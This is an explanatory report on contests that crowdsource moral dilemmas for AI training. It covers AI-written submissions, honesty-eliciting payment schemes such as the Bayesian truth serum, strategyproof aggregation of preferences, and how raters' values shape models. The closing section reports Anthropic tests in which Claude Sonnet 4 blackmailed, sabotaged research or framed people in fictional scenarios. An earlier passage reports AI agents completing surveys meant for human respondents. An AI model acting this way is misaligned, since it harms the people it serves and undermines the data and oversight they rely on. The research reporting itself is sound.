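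The pay, questions and required approval rating were the same on both sites, so none of these explains the difference. Where an organiser recruits could therefore matter a great deal. About two in five Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. Some of the Mechanical Turk participants may have been working together or running several accounts.

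Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. Their method would wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in a separate program and miss someone who retypes a model's answer.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting them. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

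None of these figures gives the rate for a dilemma contest. As the earlier calculation of hourly earnings showed, contestants would have more to gain from using a model than survey workers do, because a good dilemma can take hours and may earn nothing, while a survey answer takes a minute and is usually paid for. But a contest on ethics may also attract people who want to do the thinking themselves.

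### What happened when curl stopped paying?

Stenberg has written about the bounty's decline on his blog, including in *The pressure* (2026), a post about the strain on his team. The bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were. One report included a faked debugging session for a function that does not exist in curl.

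The project stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026. Stenberg blamed AI-written junk, worse work by people, and reporters who would argue at length for a finding but not help fix it. He suspected that money was a big part of the reason. However, other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful rise in reports. At his talk, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty described a 600% increase in reports.

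Reports fell substantially in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a site that many security researchers use, to GitHub, which hosts its code. After curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and this time they were good. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that the confirmed share had returned to 15–16%.

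According to Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, made-up reports had practically disappeared by autumn, even though AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of recent reports. During one stretch in October, about ten reports arrived each day. The curl team could not keep up, so from 26 October it asked people to report minor flaws in public, where outsiders could help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

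Ending the payments may have driven away people who sent junk. But AI tools were improving over the same months, and nobody can separate the two effects using one project's history. Curl's experience does show that people will send large volumes of AI-assisted work for no money. An organiser who replaced cash with certificates could still receive far more dilemmas than the reviewers could read.

Reviewers of dilemmas would also have a harder job than curl's team. Someone who reports a flaw can have a model write a short program that triggers it, and the team can run that program to check the flaw. A contributor can't attach anything like this to a moral argument. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours or days to assess, even when it includes such a program, and that people running the same tools send in duplicates. Contributors who give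 similar instructions to the same model could likewise submit near-identical dilemmas without knowing of each other.

### Why does it matter who wrote the dilemma?

If most contributors draft their dilemmas with the same few models, a thousand entries may contain much less variety than a thousand people would have supplied, even if each entry is good. Xu and Malkin asked survey respondents whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, including six who named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 respondents chose a scientist. This group most often chose someone they knew, such as a close friend or a relative who had died.

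Suspected AI users also gave more similar answers when asked how drone operators should handle their data. Their answers averaged 0.54 on a scale where higher scores mean closer in meaning, compared with 0.35 for everyone else. Each of their answers mentioned more points, so a reviewer reading one entry at a time would see that it was thorough but not that it resembled the others.

In these comparisons, the people who used AI may have differed from the others to begin with. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans were asked to write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, and to draft an email requesting leave. Just over half received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed.

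The AI suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54. Indian writing moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than the reverse, though both shifts were small. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 91% of texts written without AI and 84% of those written with it. For the leave requests, which contain few cultural references, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. The suggestions therefore changed how people wrote as well as which foods and festivals they mentioned.

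The essays about Diwali show how detail can be lost when people write with AI. One participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while another, with AI, wrote about lights, sweets and "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Neither is false, but a dilemma about whether to attend a family's worship would need the kind of detail that only the first contains.

Other studies of writing have mostly found similar results. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety of meaning to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people who wrote with InstructGPT produced less varied arguments than people who wrote alone. However, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning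 Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI put much more machine-written text in their essays, yet their essays were no more alike than those of students without it. The effect may depend on the task and on how people use the model.

None of these experiments tested moral answers. If models affect those too, their tendencies can end up in data labelled as human. A developer trains a model on people's judgments, a contributor asks that model for a dilemma and a solution, and the organiser records the result as a person's judgment. Another developer then trains a new model on it.

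Suppose 60% of people would put honesty first in cases like Dana's, while a current model does so 90% of the time. If contributors write half the entries themselves and have the model write the rest, 75% of the entries will put honesty first. A new model that copied that proportion would be closer to people's views than the old one, and another round using the new model would lower the figure to 67.5%. But if a model wrote nine entries in ten, the first round would only lower the figure to 87%.

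In this example, machine-written entries delay the correction of a model's bias without making it worse. The bias could grow if models also exaggerated whichever view was more common in their training data. Russo and colleagues found that models often repeat one verdict on questions that divide people, which suggests that this is possible.

A difficulty filter would complicate the loop, because a model tested on an entry it wrote will usually agree with its own answer, and the entry will fail. To pass, a contributor could ask the model for a persuasive defence of an answer that models normally reject. The answer key might then contain views that neither the model nor the contributor would otherwise defend. The model would still have influenced the subject of the dilemma and the style of the argument.

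### When does persuasion count as gaming?

Some contests openly try to change what AI models value. *Hyperstition for Animals* offered $100 for each of the ten best essays on why AI should care about animals, with a deadline of 30 April 2026. "Hyperstition" is the idea that a fiction can make itself real. The organisers promised to publish every essay on the open web, where developers collect training text. They required human authors. They wanted more pro-animal writing online, so they let people submit as many essays as they liked.

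An entrant who wrote ten essays for this contest would give the organisers what they asked for, even if the entrant didn't care about animals, because the organisers were collecting arguments, not measuring opinion. The same insincerity would do more damage in a dilemma contest, where the answer key is supposed to record what the contributor thinks is right.

Developers who collect the essays from the web, by contrast, never agreed to the contest. Anyone who visits the site can see that it pays for one side of an argument. But if copies of the essays circulate without that information, a hundred contest entries could look like independent opinions. Labelling each essay with its origin would let developers decide how much weight to give it.

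Disclosure also helps separate advocacy from gaming in an ordinary dilemma contest. A vegetarian who submits thirty original dilemmas about meat, and believes every answer, is an advocate. If she spreads them over several accounts to look like many people, or presents invented cases as real, she is gaming the contest. Her sincere entries could still skew the dataset, as any prolific contributor's could.

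A related contest allowed machine-written text. *Make the Future Non-Human Beings Deserve* announced $5,000 in prizes and directed people to a site that turns a short prompt into an essay or story. The organisers planned to offer the collection to AI laboratories for training. When they posted the announcement on LessWrong, a discussion forum, an automated check rejected it under the forum's ban on AI-written text.

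The winner of another competition, Hyperstition for Good, published the entry, *Hyperstition for Good Winner: The Uncertainty Log*, with a note saying the story was "almost entirely Claude", Anthropic's model, guided by the winner's prompts. If the story enters a training set, a model will learn from another model's depiction of a good future for animals. A developer who reads the note can leave the story out.

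### Which countermeasures work, and whom do they burden?

The easiest measure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Stenberg required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. A request may at least stop some AI agents that fill in forms by themselves. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's agent refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers, while Perplexity's completed it seven times out of 30.

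Blocking copy and paste worked badly on Mechanical Turk. At least 27% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

When readers judge by eye whether a text is AI-written, they can wrongly suspect careful writers. Two readers in Xu and Malkin's study suspected six people whom the other evidence cleared, and did not suspect eleven whom it flagged. Researchers still act on such signs. Of the 44 in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen AI-written answers, 39% rejected submissions and 16% withheld payment. A contributor who used a model only to correct their English could lose the fee for a dilemma they devised themselves.

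Organizers can cap submissions without having to judge who wrote each one. In October 2026 curl limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026). This limit and arXiv's monthly cap are too recent to evaluate. In a dilemma contest, a cap would reduce the rewards for submitting small variants and machine drafts, but it would also limit sincere advocates. Most people would lose no income, but prolific honest writers would.

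Duplicate detection would disadvantage whoever submits second. Software can compare each entry with earlier ones and, as Xu and Malkin suggest for surveys, with sample answers that the organiser generates from popular models. But two unrelated people might honestly describe the same kind of argument over a father's care. The organiser could pay both, put one version in the test and record that the problem came up twice, which would help show which dilemmas are common.

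Interviews could check whether contributors understand their own entries. Written questions may not be enough, since curl's team often received AI-written replies. In a ten-minute call, an interviewer could ask what Tomas said when Dana raised the labels, or what would change the contributor's mind. At RMB 200 an hour for the interviewer, each call would cost about RMB 33, so the organiser could afford to interview contributors whose entries were accepted. Nobody has tested this in a dilemma contest. Interviews would be hardest on people who work nights, speak the interviewer's language poorly or want to describe their workplace anonymously.

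The refund rule determines which contributors lose their deposits. Suppose each entry requires a deposit of RMB 20, which the organiser returns unless reviewers judge the entry worthless. Someone who submits 36 machine drafts and loses 30 deposits forfeits RMB 600, but can expect to earn RMB 72 in fees at a 1% acceptance rate. A careful writer gets the deposit back even if the entry is rejected. If the organiser refunded only accepted entries, a careful writer with a 10% chance of acceptance would lose an average of RMB 18 per entry, nearly as much as the RMB 20 they could expect to earn in fees.

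Stenberg considered charging reporters but decided against it. He expected international payments and refund disputes to create extra work, and feared that a charge would keep out some people with real findings. A deposit would also exclude contributors who don't have a suitable bank card or can't spare the money for several weeks.

Delayed payment gives the organiser time to compare all the entries and audit some of them before paying anyone. Suppose it picks 10% of accepted entries at random, interviews their authors and cancels all the fees of anyone who clearly did not write their own work. Someone with ten machine-written entries has a 65% chance that the audit will include at least one (1 − 0.9^10), compared with 10% for someone with a single entry. The risk therefore rises with the number of entries, and machine drafts are profitable because people can submit many of them.

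The wait would be hardest on contributors who need the money soon, but being wrongly failed would be worse. If auditors wrongly failed one honest person in twenty, someone with a single accepted dilemma would have a one in 200 chance of losing the fee. If the organiser also told the person's university, the accusation could harm them far more than losing RMB 200, so contributors should be able to appeal before anyone else is told.

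## Can payments reward sincere moral judgments?

An audit can catch contributors who didn't write their own entries, but not someone who argued in their own words for an answer they don't believe. The organiser can't solve this by paying for correct answers, because people don't agree on what Dana should do. Economists have designed payments for questions without an agreed answer, mainly for surveys and product reviews. No known contest for moral dilemmas has used them, so the evidence below comes from surveys, games and mathematical models.

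### Why not pay people for agreeing?

The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored if their labels matched. The game rewards players for guessing what others will say. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

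A contributor who expects most people to disagree with them about Dana would earn more by hiding their view, as they would with a majority panel of judges.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, in which the organiser uses each person's answer to forecast someone else's and pays the first person according to how accurate the forecast is.

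Suppose the organiser knows that, in a case like Dana's, a randomly chosen second person puts loyalty first 40% of the time when the first person does, and 20% of the time when the first person puts honesty first. Once the first person answers, the organiser uses the matching percentage to forecast the chance that the second person will choose loyalty. The fee is RMB 100 × (1 − the squared error of the forecast).

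| Person's real view | Expected fee for answering "loyalty" | Expected fee for answering "honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | RMB 76 | RMB 72 |
| Honesty | RMB 80 | RMB 84 |

Both contributors do best by answering sincerely, even though the loyalty supporter expects to be in the minority. But the organiser has to know the 40% and 20% figures beforehand, and contributors have to believe them. The scheme also rewards collusion, since each person earns RMB 96 if everyone answers "honesty" whatever they think.

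Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested whether people would exploit this weakness. Workers on Mechanical Turk played children who had each received a sweet from the same house and had to tell a clown which kind it was. Under one payment rule, a player earned $0.91 on average if everyone told the truth, but $1.20 or $1.50 if everyone claimed the same sweet. The players couldn't talk to each other, but they played for many rounds and saw a summary of earlier claims. When lying together paid better, most learned to do it. Other payment rules discouraged this but didn't make people truthful. Without peer prediction, most players told the truth.

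Lehmann notes that the game made collusion unusually easy because people played repeatedly and telling the truth took no effort. Contributors who judge a dilemma once, alongside strangers, would have less chance to collude. They would also have to think to work out their own view, which a flat fee does not encourage.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a management scientist at MIT, found a way round the need to know the percentages beforehand. In his Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each person chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will choose each one. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the score for one question in a form equivalent to this:

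score = log(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j log(p_j / x_j)

- k is the answer the person chose.
- x_j is the share of respondents who chose answer j.
- y_j is the average share that respondents predicted for answer j. It is a geometric mean, found by multiplying all n predictions together and taking the nth root.
- p_j is the share that this person predicted for answer j.
- α is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count. Frank and colleagues use 1, which makes everyone's scores add up to zero.
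- Σ_j means adding up the results for all the possible answers.

The part before the plus sign is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The rest is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 people judge Dana's dilemma, and 30 choose loyalty. The loyalty supporters predict that 40% will choose loyalty, and the honesty supporters predict 20%. With natural logarithms and α = 1, the scores are:

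| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 30% | 24.6% | +0.20 | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| Honesty | 70% | 73.4% | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

The minority wins because more people chose loyalty than participants predicted. If only 20 people had chosen it, the honesty supporters would have won. A sincere answer therefore doesn't pay every time, but each person has reason to expect it to.

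People treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A loyalty supporter expects 40% to choose loyalty and knows that honesty supporters will predict less, so they expect the average prediction to be too low. An honesty supporter expects 80% to choose honesty and knows that loyalty supporters will predict less. Each expects their own answer to be surprisingly common, although only one of them can be right. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) compares this to an exam, where two students with different answers should each write down the one they believe.

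### When can the truth serum fail?

Prelec's proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs about how others will answer, then adjust them in light of their own view. Lehmann reports that in public datasets people often start with very different beliefs. When they do, the scheme can fail for the kind of minority it is supposed to protect. For example, a woman from a small religious community who would keep quiet for Tomas's sake might think outsiders overestimate how many people share her view. She expects 10% of people to choose loyalty, but the average prediction to be 20%. She therefore expects honesty to be the surprisingly common answer, and expects to earn more by choosing it even though she rejects it.

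The proof also holds only if the sample is so large that one person's answer hardly changes the shares. In a group of five whose average prediction for loyalty is 5%, a single loyalty answer makes the actual share 20%, four times the prediction. Anyone could earn a high score by picking an answer nobody else picks. Lehmann describes later versions that work with two or three people, though they are usually more complex. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, the scores were fairly stable once ten people had answered.

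Respondents must also not collude. In the example with 100 people, suppose 20 of the 70 honesty supporters secretly agree to answer "loyalty" and predict an even split. Loyalty's share of the answers rises to 50%, but its average predicted share rises only to about 30%. Each of the 20 scores +0.53 instead of −0.08, and the dataset records an even split when the true split is 70 to 30 in favor of honesty.

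### Does it work on real people?

Weaver and Prelec asked students which names, films, drinks and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so the researchers could identify false claims. In some groups, they also paid students 25 cents for each item the students claimed to recognise. In another experiment, they asked people how much of their earnings they would donate.

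Lehmann describes a similar study by Barrage and Lee, in which students voted on whether to donate to a public good. Frank and colleagues had nearly 4,000 people flip coins in private and paid them a cent for every head they reported, so too few reported tails meant some people were lying. The table compares people who did and didn't hear that a scoring system would reward honesty.

| What people reported | Without truth scoring | With truth scoring | Honest or real-money result |
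|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising invented items | 24% | 13% | Close to 0% |
| The same, when paid to claim recognition | 55% | 16% | Close to 0% |
| Share of earnings they would donate | 77% | 47% | 44% |
| Voting to donate | 81% | 66% | 40% |
| Coin flips that came up tails | 43% | 47% | 50% |

Truth scoring helped in every row, sometimes a lot. But in these tests people had a reason to misreport, to earn money or to seem knowledgeable or generous.

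The study closest to a moral contest found no clear effect. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) asked 706 people in the UK how far they agreed with seven statements from philosophy studies, including statements about whether torture is permissible and when someone is morally responsible. One group received only a fixed payment. The other was told about the truth serum, and its top-scoring third earned an extra £1. The groups' answers did not differ significantly on any statement, although an earlier study had found differences on four. The difference on the statement about modesty narrowly missed statistical significance, and the study could have missed small effects.

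A likely explanation is that people had nothing to gain by lying about torture in an anonymous survey. Contributors to a dilemma contest have a reason to lie if they think the judges prefer one answer, so truth scoring might make more difference there. This is an extrapolation from the other experiments that a contest organiser would need to test.

### Do people understand the scoring?

Most participants never learned how the scoring worked. Frank and colleagues told them that researchers at MIT had developed "an algorithm for detecting truth telling", and that the highest scorers would earn a bonus. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", because people respond to the claim whether or not a real formula exists. In a dice-rolling experiment by Frank and colleagues, people who saw the live score for each option were not significantly more honest in their reports than people who had only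 heard about the algorithm.

Payments can have some effect even without an explanation. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec showed 27 people how much each answer earned without mentioning honesty or explaining the formula. These people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the ordinary group and 13% among those who had heard the explanation. The 27 also made fewer false claims as the survey went on. A contributor who judges two or three dilemmas wouldn't have time to learn from the payments in this way.

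Explaining the payments more fully might not help. *Belief Elicitation* describes an experiment with another scoring rule, in which participants had to report a probability that the researchers had already given them. When participants had full information about the payments, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the payment figures.

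Lehmann objects that if an organiser promises contributors that honesty pays best, the promise may be false, since it depends on other people's honesty and on the assumptions in the proof. If contributors discovered it was false, they might stop trusting the organiser's other instructions.

Payment also can't bring out a view that someone doesn't have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many annotators make up an answer on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the paper's data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A person who has never thought about references and nut allergies may sincerely give different answers on different days.

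### What if contributors want to change the model?

The truth serum is meant for people who care about the payment and not about how their answers are used. A campaigner might give up RMB 200 to influence a model that millions of people use. They could do this through strategic exaggeration, which means overstating a preference to pull the result further towards it.

Suppose five contributors rate how strongly a model should favour disclosure in cases like Dana's, from 0 to 100. Their sincere ratings are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, so the average and the median are both 50. If the last contributor says 100 instead of 70, the average rises to 56, but the median stays at 50. That person can move the median only by giving a rating below 50, which would move it away from what they want.

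The median achieves this by ignoring how strongly people feel. If the sincere ratings were 45, 45, 45, 100 and 100, the average would be 67 and the median 45. The two people who feel most strongly would have no more influence than if they had given ratings of 46.

Developers usually ask people to choose between two answers rather than rate them, but people can still exaggerate their preferences. The standard statistical model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses one kind of answer. If a person who would sincerely choose the franker answer 60% of the time chooses it 90% of the time instead, the preference will look more than five times as strong.

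Contributors can also pretend to dislike what other people want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapted here to honesty and kindness. One contributor cares only about honesty and the other only about kindness. Response A scores 0.5 on both values, while response B scores 0.75 on honesty and 0 on kindness. If both contributors are sincere, A wins with a total of 1. If the first claims to dislike kindness as much as the second likes it, their preferences about kindness cancel out and B wins. The first contributor's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

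### What does protection against exaggeration cost?

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k contributors, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable total benefit. The reason comes from voting theory, which shows that a strategyproof rule must in general either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. The loss could be much smaller when people mostly agree.

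They then propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each contributor's priorities separately, takes the median for each feature of the model's behaviour, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data. Quadrupling the comparisons from each person roughly halves the guaranteed limit on what anyone can gain by lying. In exchange, the method gives up some accuracy. Even if all k contributors sincerely agree, the guaranteed limit on its error is k times as large as for one contributor who makes the same number of comparisons.

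The guarantee also assumes that developers can adjust each feature independently. They may be able to adjust honesty separately from the length of an answer, but this is less plausible for honesty and loyalty, since a moral dilemma between the two exists only because someone can't fully satisfy both.

Kleine Buening and colleagues report that several groups proposed payment rules in 2024, often based on auctions that charge people for the effect their reports have on everyone else. They consider such payments impractical in many real applications. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests voting rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging, such as those that choose an option if it beats every other one head to head.

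*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that two simple rules are strategyproof, meaning that no contributor can gain by misreporting their preferences, if those preferences have a certain mathematical form. One rule holds a separate vote on each question and counts only which side people are on, so exaggeration has no effect. The other picks a contributor at random and follows that person's preferences. If 30% of contributors put loyalty first, the random rule follows one of them 30% of the time, whereas a majority vote would never put loyalty first.

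Voting, like the median, discards information about how much each person gains or loses. If a decision benefits three people by 1 each and harms two people by 4 each, it wins the vote even though it does more harm than good. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate their methods with real people's preferences about kidney allocation and trolley problems, but they take those preferences as given. The guarantees in both papers are mathematical, so they don't show how often real contributors exaggerate. They also count each account as a separate person, so someone with several accounts would get several votes.

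### Can any of this help people who write dilemmas?

These methods apply when many people answer the same question. An organiser could send Dana's dilemma to 100 people with a fixed list of answers, then use the truth serum to set their payments or combine their views by vote.

At first, only the author of a new dilemma has answered it, so the organiser can't compare how common each answer is with how common people predicted it would be, or take a group's median. The organiser could collect other people's answers later and score the author's answer against them, but the author would still control the question. An author who wanted a high score could write only dilemmas in which their own view was likely to be more common than people expect. The score also wouldn't measure whether the dilemma was realistic, original or worth asking about, or how good a written justification was.

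The organiser could pay authors a fee for writing clear and realistic dilemmas and pay other people to judge them. Authors would then have no reason to hide their views, because their fee wouldn't depend on the answer. This would cost more, and authors could still choose subjects or details that favoured one side.

Even perfect sincerity wouldn't make the judges representative. If 70% of academics and 50% of the public would put honesty first, a truth serum that worked on every academic would still give 70%. The academics' predictions wouldn't reveal the gap either, because they would be predicting one another's answers. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate parts and choosing suitable people and methods for each. For Dana's dilemma, an organiser could ask nursery cooks how dangerous the labelling mistakes are, and ask a random sample of the public how much loyalty she owes Tomas.

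## Do contributors' values reach the trained model?

Nursery cooks' answers to Dana's dilemma may differ from those of a random sample of the public, but the difference can affect real employers like Dana only once a developer trains or tests a model on the answers. Before then, the developer may mix the answers with other data, average them, rewrite them or filter them, and each step can weaken or strengthen a skew in the dataset. The experiments below changed who rated a model's answers, which answers people could choose between, or what moral text a model trained on. None used data from a dilemma contest, so applying their results to one is an extrapolation.

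### Do different raters produce different models?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and showed each of them five answers that an AI model without safety filters had given to prompts related to gender. Participants rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All participants rated answers from the same pool of 1,761, so the groups were not reacting to different topics.

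The researchers then trained separate copies of seven fairly small models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored what the trained models wrote.

| Groups | How they rated the answers | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Men rated them 18% less toxic | Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic |
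| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware | Models trained on liberals' ratings were 4.9 points more emotionally aware |
| Black and White participants | Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware | Models trained on White participants' ratings were 4.6 points more emotionally aware |

The points are percentage points. The percentages in the middle column come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably refer to odds rather than distances along the five-point scale.

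The group that saw more emotional awareness in the answers produced models with less of it, likely because the ratings of people already satisfied with an answer change the model less. The scores also depend on who judges the models. GPT-4o-mini, which did the scoring, agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a conservative reader might have found the models trained on conservatives' ratings considerate.

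These gaps are small compared with the effect of training itself. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings made the models about 24 points less toxic, nearly seven times the 3.5-point gap between the men's and women's models. If the gap scales with the share of men among the raters, a crowd that is 89% male, as OpenAssistant's survey suggested its volunteers were, would produce a model only about 1.4 points more toxic than an evenly mixed crowd would (0.39 × 3.5). People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so "women's ratings" describes a tendency rather than a shared view. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

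How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than who the raters were. Raters of the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time, and the researchers tried five ways of dealing with this:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| The average for each answer | 22.9 |
| The majority rating | 15.8 |
| One person's rating | 14.6 |
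| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Switching from every rating to the majority rating lowered performance by 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between the men's and women's models. Keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many examples, but that can't fully explain the difference, because averaging leaves only one rating per answer and worked nearly as well. The number of examples may explain the last row, because requiring agreement would leave only about 260 of the 1,761 answers.

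This is a reason for contest organisers to publish each judge's vote instead of only the verdict. It does not prove that minority views reach the trained model when a developer keeps every rating. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness, and a model could become less toxic without moving closer to what the dissenting raters wanted.

### What changes when different people choose the model?

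Those participants judged answers to questions the researchers had picked, whereas contest entrants pick their own. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, participants also chose what to talk about. Its researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific. In Britain and the United States, they matched the samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 national studies with quotas so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. Participants earned £9 an hour and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer.

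People's backgrounds had some influence on the subjects they raised. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people born in the United States asked about abortion more than those from any other region. The researchers tested many links between background and topic, and 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. The instructions also influenced the subjects. People turned to abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked for something controversial, and to relationships, job hunting and religion when asked for something connected to their values. A dilemma contest would probably also get different subjects if it changed its entrants or its call for entries.

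Geography also affected which models people preferred. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, Llama-7B fell seven in Asia and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of this movement is probably noise, since even random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

The researchers then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. Larger groups tended to choose models that the population liked better. In the American sample, a group of 100 men made a worse choice for the population than a representative group of 100 did. A group of 100 White participants seemed to do slightly better than a representative group when the researchers averaged over the whole population, but that average hid the fact that non-White people were worse off with the White group's choice.

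No choice of model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model among Americans had only a 45% chance of giving the answer a person liked best of those they saw. PRISM trained no models, so its results concern the choice between existing ones. But developers also make this kind of choice whenever they compare several versions of a model and release the one that raters like best.

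### Can raters pass on a value that no answer expresses?

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One person might want comfort drawn from their faith and another secular advice. If all the answers on offer are secular, a religious rater will pick the best-written one, and the dataset will record nothing about religion.

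To find out how often this might happen, the researchers had the polling company YouGov survey about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region. Participants chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations. Most sets of answers ranged either from traditional to secular values or from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on personal autonomy ("self-expression").

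People in every country differed widely. When given the same requests, 21 language models almost always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English. Only 41% of the human participants' scores fell within the models' range. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security.

The researchers next tested whether training could correct the tilt. They used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a rater who always favours one value, such as tradition, and trained two Llama models on its choices. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models expressed that value better than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. The result was the same with PRISM's own answers, although they came from 21 different models.

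When the researchers asked a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," rather than asking for four separate answers, the share of sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. Models fine-tuned on choices among these answers beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The same GPT-4o judge made the choices and scored the results, so the experiment showed how well a model could learn a preference but didn't test whether people with that preference would be happy with the model.

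Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 paid annotators. These annotators were a separate group from the 15,000 survey participants but came from the same five countries, and 2,215 of them form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The annotators earned a fixed hourly rate of $28 to $90, depending on country and education, so they had no prize to compete for.

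Contributors to a dilemma contest write the answers themselves, so a traditionalist who thinks a son owes his parents obedience can say so even if no model would have suggested it. That view can still be lost if a developer keeps only the question, has a model generate four answers and asks annotators to compare them. All four might advise the son to follow his own path.

### How far does moral training spread?

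Even when a dataset contains a value, the model may learn it only for cases like those in the dataset. Anthropic encountered this problem when it used fictional workplace scenarios to test whether its model Claude would blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to solve the problem.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, some 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), reduced the rate only to 15%. When the researchers changed the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

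They then trained the model on examples less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice. Just 3 million tokens of this brought the misbehaviour close to zero, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Training the model to advise people had changed how it acted when it was the one in the dilemma. The results also suggest that the justifications in a dilemma contest may be as useful to a developer as the answers.

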